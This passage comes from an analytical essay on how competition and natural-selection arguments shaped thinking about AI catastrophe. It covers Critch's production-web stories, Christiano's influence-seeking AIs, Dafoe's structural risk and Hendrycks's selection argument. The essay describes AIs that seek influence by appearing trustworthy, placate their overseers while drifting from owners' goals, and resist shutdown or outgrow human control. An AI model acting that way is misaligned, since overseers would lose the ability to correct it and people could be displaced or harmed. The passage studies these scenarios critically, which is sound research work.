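But selection arguments never disappeared. Hanson updated his frontier model in 2008, and Shulman wrote about competition among ems in 2010 and among space colonists in 2012. *Superintelligence* has a chapter on multipolar outcomes, which the book's online reading group discussed in a separate session, listed in *Reading group*. The Jane Street vote also suggests that the idea of a fast local takeoff was far from settled, at least outside Yudkowsky's circle. This evidence comes from a small number of writers, so "eclipse" fairly describes a change in what the most influential of them worked on, but it is too strong for the field as a whole.

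Yudkowsky's conditions for cumulative selection did not rule out one-step selection, and he relied on one-step selection himself when he argued for a Sysop and against a future without a singleton. So the natural-selection arguments probably didn't fade because someone had refuted them.

Natural-selection arguments may also have faded because a fast takeoff would make them irrelevant. If one AI will soon control everything, it doesn't matter which traits would have spread among many. This is a good reason to set selection aside, but only for someone confident that takeoff will be both fast and local. Hanson thought this very unlikely, and anyone undecided had reason to keep studying competition.

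The explanation that best fits the texts is that supporters of a singleton made the selection arguments part of their own case. Yudkowsky (2001, 2008) and Bostrom (2004) wanted a singleton partly because they feared what competition would do without one. Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) makes a similar argument and ends with the hope of a superintelligence with human values that could stop destructive competition.

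People who expected a fast takeoff could accept selection arguments and still pay them little attention. If the first superintelligence will end competition, the urgent task is to give it good goals, and there is little reason to study how competing AIs would evolve. But if takeoff is slow and many projects keep pace with each other, no single one can end the competition, and selection continues among AIs and the organisations that use them.

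## Critch's stories of failure that no single agent causes

If no single project can end the competition, the competition itself may cause harm, even when no AI plots to take control and nobody wants the result. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrated this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) with a set of stories in which ordinary business rivalry ends in human extinction. He built on several writers who had worked on the idea since 2014.

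### Moloch and an economy without people

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) described what he called multipolar traps. Several parties compete for something, and one of them finds it can get ahead by sacrificing something else they all value. The others have to make the same sacrifice or lose. Afterwards, their relative positions are about the same as before, but all of them have lost what they sacrificed. In overfishing, for example, a crew that leaves the young fish alone earns less and saves few of them, because its rivals catch them.

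Alexander asked who keeps such a system going if everyone hates it, and he answered with the ancient god Moloch, taken from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In a passage that *Notes From Moloch* reproduces, he explains that imagining the system as an agent shows how far it is from being one.

In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander (2016) applies this to companies. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers are supporting their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software, and each change raises profits. Later, an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry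 raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without doing anyone any good.

Alexander had doubts about his own story, in which a steel company that wanted only mining robots and a robot company that wanted only steel could trade with each other forever. He thought such a closed loop would probably form only by accident, because the first companies have to sell to people and the next ones to companies that sell to people. People would also remain the ultimate shareholders. One reader added that even if most people lost their jobs, a few million very rich owners of the first AIs would still be consumers.

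Alexander thought the most plausible accident was a build-up of small errors. A hundred layers of companies might lie between a mine and the people it ultimately serves, each slightly off from what the next layer wants. If each layer preserved 99% of the purpose and the errors never cancelled out, only 37% would be left after a hundred layers.

He also worried that automated companies would be very hard to regulate. A ride-sharing program that took payment in digital currency and bought its own computing power would have no office to close and no manager to arrest. Lawmakers would have to trust that its programmers had given it good goals. Still, he expected superintelligence to emerge from a laboratory before an economy like this could form.

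### Structural risk and value erosion

The political scientist Allan Dafoe brought similar ideas into the study of AI governance. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda from Oxford, lists four sources of catastrophic risk: totalitarian rule that nobody can overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman AI with the wrong goals, and "systematic value erosion from competition". Value erosion happens when each actor repeatedly has to choose between what it ultimately wants and what would make it more competitive.

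Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that analysts had focused too much on misuse and accidents. Both categories focus on the last cause in a chain, either the person who misused a system or the system that failed. Analysts who take a structural view look at the incentives that made the harm likely, and assume that changing one agent's behaviour often leaves the risk about the same. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

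Their main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. The engineers expected a cautious car to be selected against, and they acted before that had happened, so competition can cause harm before anybody loses.

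Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, an essay on the field's aims, extends this from safety to anything people value. If upholding a value makes competitors perform worse, intense competition gives decision-makers a reason to sacrifice it. Dafoe gives privacy and relative equality as possible present-day examples. In the long run, countries, companies or AIs with bad values could spread and become permanent. He cites Bostrom's 2004 essay for this, so the selection argument was still used in AI governance while much of the technical work aimed to make individual systems safe. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, a later handbook chapter, adds that global institutions could in principle control such competition, but great-power rivalry makes it especially hard.

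### Influence-seeking, and delegation to many AIs

Christiano found a role for selection inside AI training as well as between companies. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways things could go wrong if nobody solves intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants.

In one story, machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue than other goals. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints. As AI gets better at improving the numbers, companies, governments and investors may lose track of what the numbers were supposed to measure.

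The other is a selection argument. Training tries out huge numbers of ways for an AI to make decisions and keeps those that score well. Some of these might lead the AI to seek influence for its own sake. An influence-seeking AI that understands its situation well enough will also score well in training, because that is how it gains influence. Testing for trustworthiness may not help, because the AI can gain influence by seeming trustworthy.

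Christiano didn't know how often this would happen. Influence is useful for many different goals, whereas the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. But training gradually changes whatever already works, so an AI might acquire roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

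Such AIs would be useful and seem harmless until society depended on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed at once. A war or a cyberattack might then start a chain of failures. Christiano thought the same danger would arise whether the selection happened inside one computer or across an economy of competing firms.

In their 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), Critch and the machine learning researcher David Krueger look at what could still go wrong if each person could safely delegate to an AI. They distinguish "single/single delegation", in which one person or group delegates to one AI system, from "multi/multi delegation", which involves several of each. They are most concerned about "prepotent" AI, whose effects on the world would be both transformative and impossible for humanity to stop.

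Such a system might not have a single developer. In one of their examples, one group releases an AI that manages machine learning projects but lacks some key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies this ability, and the AI finds it. Neither group built the dangerous system, and each may have had good local reasons to continue its work.

Critch and Krueger compare this risk to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. As a hopeful example, they note that engineers without a formal hierarchy have agreed on the basic protocols of the internet. They don't predict which example the future will resemble, but they think it wise to prepare for the bad one.

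### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch's 2021 post calls the process behind this kind of failure a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. A RAAP tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch illustrates it with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the path and the rest follow, and people can swap places along the way.

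To keep one member of a group of friends away from a restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that person to leave the group. Critch thinks some dangers from AI are similar. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the incentives that all the systems and companies face.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a sociologically minded researcher, helped with the concept of agent-agnostic processes. Commenting as tkgilbert, he wrote that a process is agent-agnostic when people's roles, such as producer and consumer, explain its course better than the particular people or firms in those roles. He thought market failure was the most likely route to disaster and might call for new uses of antitrust law.

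A RAAP needn't be harmful. Critch supports a proposal for competition among private regulators of AI, and he admires the routines that keep safety-critical organisations running well as their staff change. Some RAAPs also involve no selection. The friends going to dinner, for example, don't compete, and none of them multiplies or disappears.

### The production web

The main story in the post is about companies, and its original version, 1a, goes like this:

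1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Technology companies use it to make software that helps managers run a business.
2. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so companies in almost every industry adopt it.
3. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities make deals faster than others, and trade more and more with each other and with robotic factories. They become a "production web" that needs no input from companies outside it.
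4. One of them develops an engineering assistant, which can also improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies. The workers get very generous retirement packages.
5. The companies sell people an abundance of cheap goods. They pay each other in digital currencies, because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they would need to understand what the companies are doing. Even company boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just placating them.
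6. People eventually realise that the companies are pursuing objectives that conflict with human survival. By then, they rely on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down.
7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

Courts don't stop this, because antitrust law judges companies largely by what they do for consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods.

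Version 1b changes the order of automation. Software replaces engineers first, and one company later develops a management assistant. Chief technology officers lose their jobs before chief executives do, but the result is the same production web.

In version 1c, the banks keep up by automating, so the companies still use them. Governments respond by demanding detailed reports on how companies spend their money and how the spending will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax their rules too or become less important. Some people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but a shutdown would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

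The versions all share the pressure to produce more, the shift from human to automated control, and the ending. Critch points out that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, as long as they eventually do. Version 1c also moves the selection from companies to countries, as Bostrom did in his 2004 essay.

The three versions illustrate what robustness would look like, but they aren't evidence for it, because Critch wrote them all to end the same way. A reviewer on the forum where he published the post was very enthusiastic about it but questioned the assumption that much of the economy will always adopt the most efficient method. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to automation. The stories would be more convincing if Critch had shown that similar pressures have overcome such resistance in many industries and countries.

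### Competitive pressure as a control loop

Critch suggests that a robust process probably has a control loop that keeps it on course. A thermostat is one example. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the heating comes on and warms it again. Closing one radiator has little effect, because the others run for longer.

In the production web, a company that keeps human managers takes longer to make decisions. It loses business to faster rivals and has to automate or shrink. In both cases, automated companies handle more of the economy. The process works the same way whether companies automate management or engineering first, and whether banks automate or companies stop using them.

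Suppose a hundred companies of equal size share a market and ten of them are automated. The automated ones grow by 20% a year, and the others shrink by 5%. After ten years, automated companies have 53% of the market. If a tenth of the remaining conventional business also switches to automation each year, their share is 92%.

Now suppose that one conventional company decides never to automate. After ten years, its market share has fallen from 1% to about 0.3%, and automated companies still have about 92%. The decision affects the company itself but hardly changes the overall market. A rule that slowed all the automated companies, or an agreement among all hundred companies, would make far more difference.

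Critch compares explanations based on agents and those based on processes to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body at different levels. Looking at the agents suggests giving every AI a strong aversion to pushing people aside, while looking at the process suggests reducing competitive pressure and finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch thinks both approaches are valuable and probably necessary.

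### Where selection enters

In Critch's story, selection works in two ways: slow companies lose business and shrink, or they copy the methods of faster ones. Dafoe described the same two routes in an 80,000 Hours interview, saying that groups either adopt an advantageous technology or lose their resources to a "more fit group". In the example above, the shrinking of slow companies is enough to bring automated companies to 53%, and copying accounts for the rest.

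The variants here are companies and their ways of working. The AI doesn't need to reproduce, mutate, pass anything on or want to survive, and the same software could run every company without changing. One-step selection is enough, so Yudkowsky's conditions for cumulative selection are not much of an obstacle.

But selection explains only part of the story. It gives a reason to expect more automation and less human oversight, because both make companies faster. It doesn't show that the surviving companies will take the water and farmland that people need. A company could be fully automated, grow as fast as any other, and still pay its profits to shareholders who want to stay alive. The last two steps of the story need a separate explanation of why companies wouldn't do this.

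### The fast version

Version 1d takes little more than a year. A fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency, GasCoin. To get people to use it, CoinMart releases free software for building decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that can arrange and carry out deals without human managers. These DAOs search the web for profitable deals, negotiate them by email and take a cut.

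There are five DAOs after 30 days and dozens after 60. They buy computing power to get better at bargaining, and by day 90 many can predict the behaviour of human institutions very reliably. Some run anonymous news sites that publish true information about companies, chosen to make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, DAOs have agreements with almost every major company.

One DAO makes a fortune on the stock market and starts giving houses away. It hires about 100,000 carpenters, who work with robots in teams of ten. Each team can build a house in six hours, and the teams together build 10,000 a day. Homeowners whose property loses value get free cars and yachts so that they won't push for regulation. The public is delighted, so governments are slower to act than they would be in a pandemic.

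In the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory produces about five more per day until it runs out of resources. If every factory built five successors in one day and then closed, one would become nearly ten million in ten days. The three DAOs divide the planet among themselves rather than fight, and each expands as fast as it can to prepare for a possible war. This version does contain a replicating population, but the DAOs are beyond human control before the factories start to spread.

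Critch includes fast stories partly because they involve the fewest human decisions, so computer scientists can specify them more easily. Including them also separates his argument from the debate about takeoff speed, since he expects several competing agents whether takeoff is fast or slow. He thinks self-building factories are more likely with competition than with a singleton, because competition selects for agents that produce things quickly.

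Another of his fast stories, the "flash war", doesn't involve selection. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation against any attack. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In one variant the machines retaliate automatically, and in another, people act on the false alarm. Better sensors would make this less likely, and so would a way for the countries to back down.

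### What if every company's AI serves its shareholders?

Christiano raised the main objection to the production web in the comments. If every company's AI really worked for its shareholders, he asked, when would it use the company's resources against them? He argued that an aligned company could still be fully automated, trade with others and produce as efficiently as possible. Its AI would have good reason to warn the board that the companies were heading for disaster. When food and oxygen ran short, the AI should work as hard to secure them as other companies' AIs work to secure electricity.

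Critch replied that the boards would gradually give up the oversight that keeps an AI aligned. At first, an automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. The AI may warn that this will make its decisions worse, and the board may tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree on a limit, which Critch called a bargaining failure.

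He also thought Christiano was treating alignment as all or nothing, when it is a matter of degree. Because 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero, small errors could add up to a disaster over very many decisions, much as in Alexander's hundred layers of companies. This assumes that errors compound and nobody corrects them. An AI that wanted to be corrected might catch many of them.

Christiano answered that Critch had described a plain case of misalignment. Alignment researchers are trying to prevent exactly this kind of AI, one that keeps the board content while drifting further from what its members want, or that takes people's property and refuses to return it. On this view, the production web fails because the AIs don't do what their owners want, and the best remedy is to fix the AIs.

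The text of the story supports Christiano here. Critch writes that the companies' real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters left over from early training, which is already an alignment failure. Competition explains why boards would hand their companies over to such systems. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman similarly said that competitive pressure is the main reason people would give poorly aligned AIs enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

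### How much does it cost to keep humans in charge?

Much of the remaining disagreement was about the size of the competitive disadvantage. Critch worried that agents whose only aim was to acquire more resources would outcompete agents that also valued, for example, good relationships with their children. Christiano thought this would happen extremely slowly. He gave the example of someone who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only about a third.

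Critch accepted that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but expected it to be a larger disadvantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. One of them develops a subculture that cares more about efficient business. This subculture makes the whole culture faster and more productive, so the other culture lets a similar one develop to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders, but the efficient subcultures eventually control both cultures.

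Christiano asked why the subculture would be better at gaining influence, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest. Critch answered that simple goals are easier to bargain over. Companies could agree to produce more without agreeing on what makes a good life. Christiano objected that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with a Chinese rival would lose out to one that charged for them, so competition wouldn't favour that kind of cooperation. Critch replied that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both would benefit.

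As with Bostrom's agents who spend on play, the outcome depends on the size of the handicap, which here is how much oversight slows a company down. In Christiano's savings example, the handicap is the cost of spending some of the proceeds on people, which could well be small. For Critch's boards, it is the time a human takes to understand and approve decisions, which could become a very large handicap as machines get faster. Alignment research could reduce this delay by making AIs that need fewer checks.

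Shulman doubted that governments would let things go so far. A few powerful states can regulate companies, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. Honest AIs would warn these states' leaders that they and everyone else were about to die. The states would be few enough to reach an agreement, and they could slow down somewhat and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Another commenter replied that leaders might trust well-meaning AIs that were good at most things but bad at judging the risk of war. Shulman thought AIs powerful enough to be given control of nuclear weapons could probably forecast that risk.

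Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humans died out, without anyone intending it. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at most at about 3%. These personal estimates reverse the usual priorities of people who expected a fast, local takeoff.

Neither man thought the other's work was useless. The AI researcher Rohin Shah suggested in a newsletter that the story needs failures of both alignment and coordination, and that fixing either would make it implausible. Critch agreed. He wanted more researchers to work on bargaining and cooperation because he expected technology companies to work on alignment anyway. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argued that people with aligned AIs could ask them to solve the cooperation problems. That would work only if people had the AIs and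 listened to their advice before competition committed them to a dangerous course.

In October 2024, Critch returned to the subject in a post about why he had chosen to work on AI for healthcare. He called the gradual replacement of people throughout industry, until the economy no longer needs humans or provides what they need to live, "industrial dehumanization". Healthcare exists to keep people alive and well, so strengthening it is one way to change what the economy produces without aligning every company. But as long as hospitals have to earn their income from people, this approach depends on people still having money to spend.

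## Why selection arguments regained standing after 2022

Critch published his stories in 2021, and Christiano and Dafoe had written about similar dangers two or three years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the commercial race that followed can't have started the revival. It could still explain why selection arguments then reached many more people.

Few people had written about selection arguments before. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses "evolutionary futures", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A footnote lists eight of the "relatively few works" that consider such futures at length. Six people wrote them, and three are by Hanson. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, calls them a "new class" of argument about AI catastrophe, and its four examples of gradual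 disempowerment all date from 2025.

### The reasons that authors give

The writers who revived selection arguments have mostly argued for their view without saying how they came to hold it. Their own accounts of what changed their minds would be the best evidence of what caused the revival.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, rejects the idea that a single AI will escape from a laboratory and suddenly control the world. He points out that this assumes an almost overnight takeoff in a world without other advanced AIs. He finds it more reasonable to expect many useful AIs, "as is the case now", that gradually become competent at particular tasks. His argument therefore rested partly on the state of the industry in 2023, which already had many AIs that were improving step by step.

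His other reasons for expecting many AIs would have applied equally in 2008. Several AIs can work in parallel, armies and companies want different things from them, and a varied group of models is usually more accurate than a single model. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, adds that domination by a single agent "imposes many inefficiencies". These are good reasons, but they don't show that the AIs will have many owners. One company could run a million specialised agents and domesticate them by choosing which to copy.

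The record since 2023 fits the view that AI progress is gradual. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. This progress was extremely fast, but it took several years and happened in public, unlike the sudden jump Yudkowsky defended in 2008. It doesn't refute him, though, because he also expected some slower years first.

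Selection arguments also regained standing because engineers changed how they build AI. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI's goals come from its designers, which made natural selection look like a poor guide. But engineers no longer write goals into an AI line by line. Hendrycks contrasts Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program, whose explicit rules people could inspect, with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Language models then picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor foreseen. Hendrycks notes that researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them.

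The change in methods is probably the best-supported explanation for the return of selection arguments, because Christiano had already argued in 2019 that training can produce goals that nobody chose. But training can produce such goals in a single AI with no rivals, so the change helps the case for a dangerous singleton as much as it helps selection arguments.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that competition could push people aside even if AIs faithfully followed their operators' goals. Current models mostly do what users ask, and *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, says that people are at least learning how to align AI systems. This progress may have turned attention towards competition, but neither source says that it did.

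### How close the competitors are in 2026

By late 2026, several companies had models of similar strength. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot 55, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each. New models from Anthropic and OpenAI followed within weeks. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on one index and was three points behind on another.

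Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. The open-weight field is far more crowded than the closed one, where Interconnects counts four substantial providers. Moonshot's competitors include Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that these three companies' latest models all scored lower than Kimi.

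In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap for each open-weight model as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
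| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points on the index that Raschka used. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found a lag of four to six months on public sets and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they haven't released. The best open model could therefore be well over three months behind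 the best closed one.

### Copies, agents and open weights

Publishing a model's weights lets it spread beyond its developer's hardware. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were out, other organisations could run and modify the model on their own machines (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). A closed model can spread only as fast as its owner finds hardware for it, and its owner can withdraw it.

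Strong open-weight models can't have prompted Hendrycks's 2023 paper, because the earliest model in the table came out more than a year after it. They may have added to the interest in selection since then. Open weights are relevant to his argument, since his lecture slides count running a downloaded model as one form of copying.

The spread of AI agents also came too late to explain why selection arguments first regained standing. In 2023, Hendrycks was mostly describing a future in which companies adapt agents to their own needs. Those agents now exist, and researchers can use them to test selection directly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), 20 AI agents sell answers to arithmetic questions, each with its own version of a short written instruction. When an agent goes bankrupt, the experimenters replace it with a new one, whose instruction is an altered copy of the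 instruction used by one of the five most profitable agents. In a comparison group, they choose which agent to copy at random.

The agents developed undesirable traits that nobody had directly rewarded. Only their instructions changed between generations, so this kind of selection doesn't require retraining a model. But the experimenters deliberately built copying and inheritance into their market. They showed that selection works under those conditions, but did not show that real markets already meet them.

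### New fields

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes the earlier warnings as largely abstract. Researchers from several fields have since added models and evidence. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* follows six types of AI, equally common at the start, over 200 AI generations, in an example adapted from a 2012 paper by Thomas Brennan and the finance economist Andrew Lo. The dispute has also reached the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, one of the best-known general science journals, which published a reply by the philosopher Maarten Boudry that *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) cites.

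Economists have made the argument about competing firms more exact. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that replaces workers saves on wages, but the workers then have less to spend, which hurts every firm. As an invented example, suppose each of ten firms can save $10 million by automating, and each firm's layoffs cost the ten firms a total of $15 million in lost sales, shared equally. A firm that automates alone saves $10 million and loses only $1.5 million. If all ten automate, each saves $10 million and loses $15 million.

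A monopolist would bear the whole $15 million, so it would keep its staff. The model therefore predicts the worst outcomes in fragmented industries that use the most capable AI, rather than among dominant technology companies. It covers one sector and one period, with identical firms, so no firms multiply or die out. Strictly, it is an argument about incentives rather than selection, but it adds a reason to expect the automation that Critch's production web depends on.

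Assadi uses the history of farming, which supported more people on the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Early farmers were also sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although most people probably wouldn't have chosen it. But Assadi, like Hanson, thinks the modern world has been changing too fast for selection to keep up.

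These authors helped the revival grow, but several cite Hendrycks or *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they didn't begin it. Three explanations have direct support because authors themselves use them as arguments: many AIs already existed, their abilities grew gradually, and training had replaced design. The evidence for two other explanations, open weights and large numbers of agents, is mainly that they fit the theory and became important at about the right time.

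### The case for a single winner since 2025

Some people still defended the older view. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that AIs wouldn't need to hate people to do this. If they cared nothing for people and used the world's resources for their own ends, people would die as a side effect. The book uses human evolution as an analogy for training, so a kind of selection still plays a role, but it happens during the development of a single AI and doesn't require rivals.

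*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives competition a larger role. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo that September, describes it as a rapid path to superintelligence in which a race between the United States and China increases the danger and misaligned AI may take over. Competition explains why AI development is rushed, as it did for Yudkowsky in 2004, and the competition could end when an AI wins.

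AI that does AI research could make this happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explains the idea of a "software-only singularity", in which the supply of chips and real-world data stays about the same, but better AIs use it more efficiently to build still better AIs. If the loop continues long enough, ten years of progress might take six months.

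There are signs that the loop has begun. Patel cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its own AI. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer.

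Patel's change of mind is the clearest in this debate, and it favours the older view. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI was a couple of years, possibly only months, from matching the best human AI researchers, and that it would match the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI proves things but shows little sign of asking powerful questions. Patel answered that AI research needs such questions less than mathematics does, because a company only has to find which training recipes work.

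Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to expect the loop to run that far. He gave it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Patel noted that the two agreed more than he had expected, since even Erdil's estimate is high enough that people should plan for it. Even a sceptic about fast takeoff therefore sees up to a one in five chance that the slow growth selection arguments usually depend on will end within three years.

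Whether a three-month lead matters depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every year, a project that is 93 days ahead is about 1.2 times as capable as its follower. If it doubles every month, the project is about 8 times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 10,000 times. If ten years of progress took six months, a rival that started 93 days late would be behind by about five years of progress at the old pace. Open-weight developers could go from close competitors to irrelevant ones without slowing down.

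Automated research restores only half of the old premise, though. A single winner also needs a lead over its nearest rival, and in November 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were almost equally capable. Patel's figures come from both companies, so both seem to be speeding up. If they keep pace with each other, or steal or copy each other's methods, a very fast takeoff could still leave several competitors and give anyone much less time to restrain them.

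Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that people will most likely lose influence gradually for a while, perhaps until machines run much of the military. He then expects a faster loss of power, such as a coup, which the gradual loss will have made easier.

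## Hendrycks's 2023 argument that natural selection favors AIs over humans

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, published the most direct version of the selection argument in March 2023 and revised it that July. Hendrycks wrote for general readers, with almost no mathematics. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. AIs will differ from each other, later AIs will resemble earlier ones, and some kinds will spread faster than others. Natural selection needs nothing more.
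2. Competition among companies and among militaries will make this selection strong, and will weaken the safety measures that might have counteracted it.
3. Natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior, and the forces that produce cooperation in nature mostly won't make AIs kind to people.
4. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish.
5. AIs will also become far more capable than people, so people may lose control of them.

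Hendrycks uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: variation, retention and differences in fitness. Retention means only that new versions resemble old ones, so AIs can meet this condition without reproducing. A company that trains a model from scratch still reuses designs and data that worked before. Companies also imitate their rivals. For example, Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022, and its replacement runs on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

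To show how competition can override caution, Hendrycks imagines a government that is certain to lose a war unless it gives its AIs more autonomy. It might accept a 10% chance of losing control of them. If the other side reasons the same way and the two risks are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one side loses control.

Hendrycks contrasts his view with older accounts in which flawed training produces one AI with a fanatical goal. He argues that if many AIs compete, one obsessed with paperclips would lose out to others without the obsession. He thinks the conditions for selection are so easy to meet that the only open question is how strong selection will be. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* restated the argument in June 2023.

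### A broad sense of "selfish"

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others. This information can be anything that its copies or successors inherit, such as code or a design. The AI needn't intend this. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, acts without malice or thought when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

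In Hendrycks's argument, an AI that takes someone's job often counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of humans. The same is true of an AI that helps engineers build a more capable successor that is harder to understand, or one so charming that its users would protest its deletion.

Selfishness in this sense can include self-sacrifice. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder helps its relatives survive, and they share many of its genes. Hendrycks similarly counts an AI as selfish if it makes sacrifices for other AIs but not for people.

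Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that it is too easy to show that selection favors it. When room is limited, almost anything that helps an AI spread does so at the expense of something else. Even a spell-checker that replaced proofreaders would count as selfish. But people would lose control because of much narrower traits, such as deceiving overseers or resisting shutdown, and evidence that the market favors AIs that replace workers does not show that it favors those traits.

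### Handing over decisions one at a time

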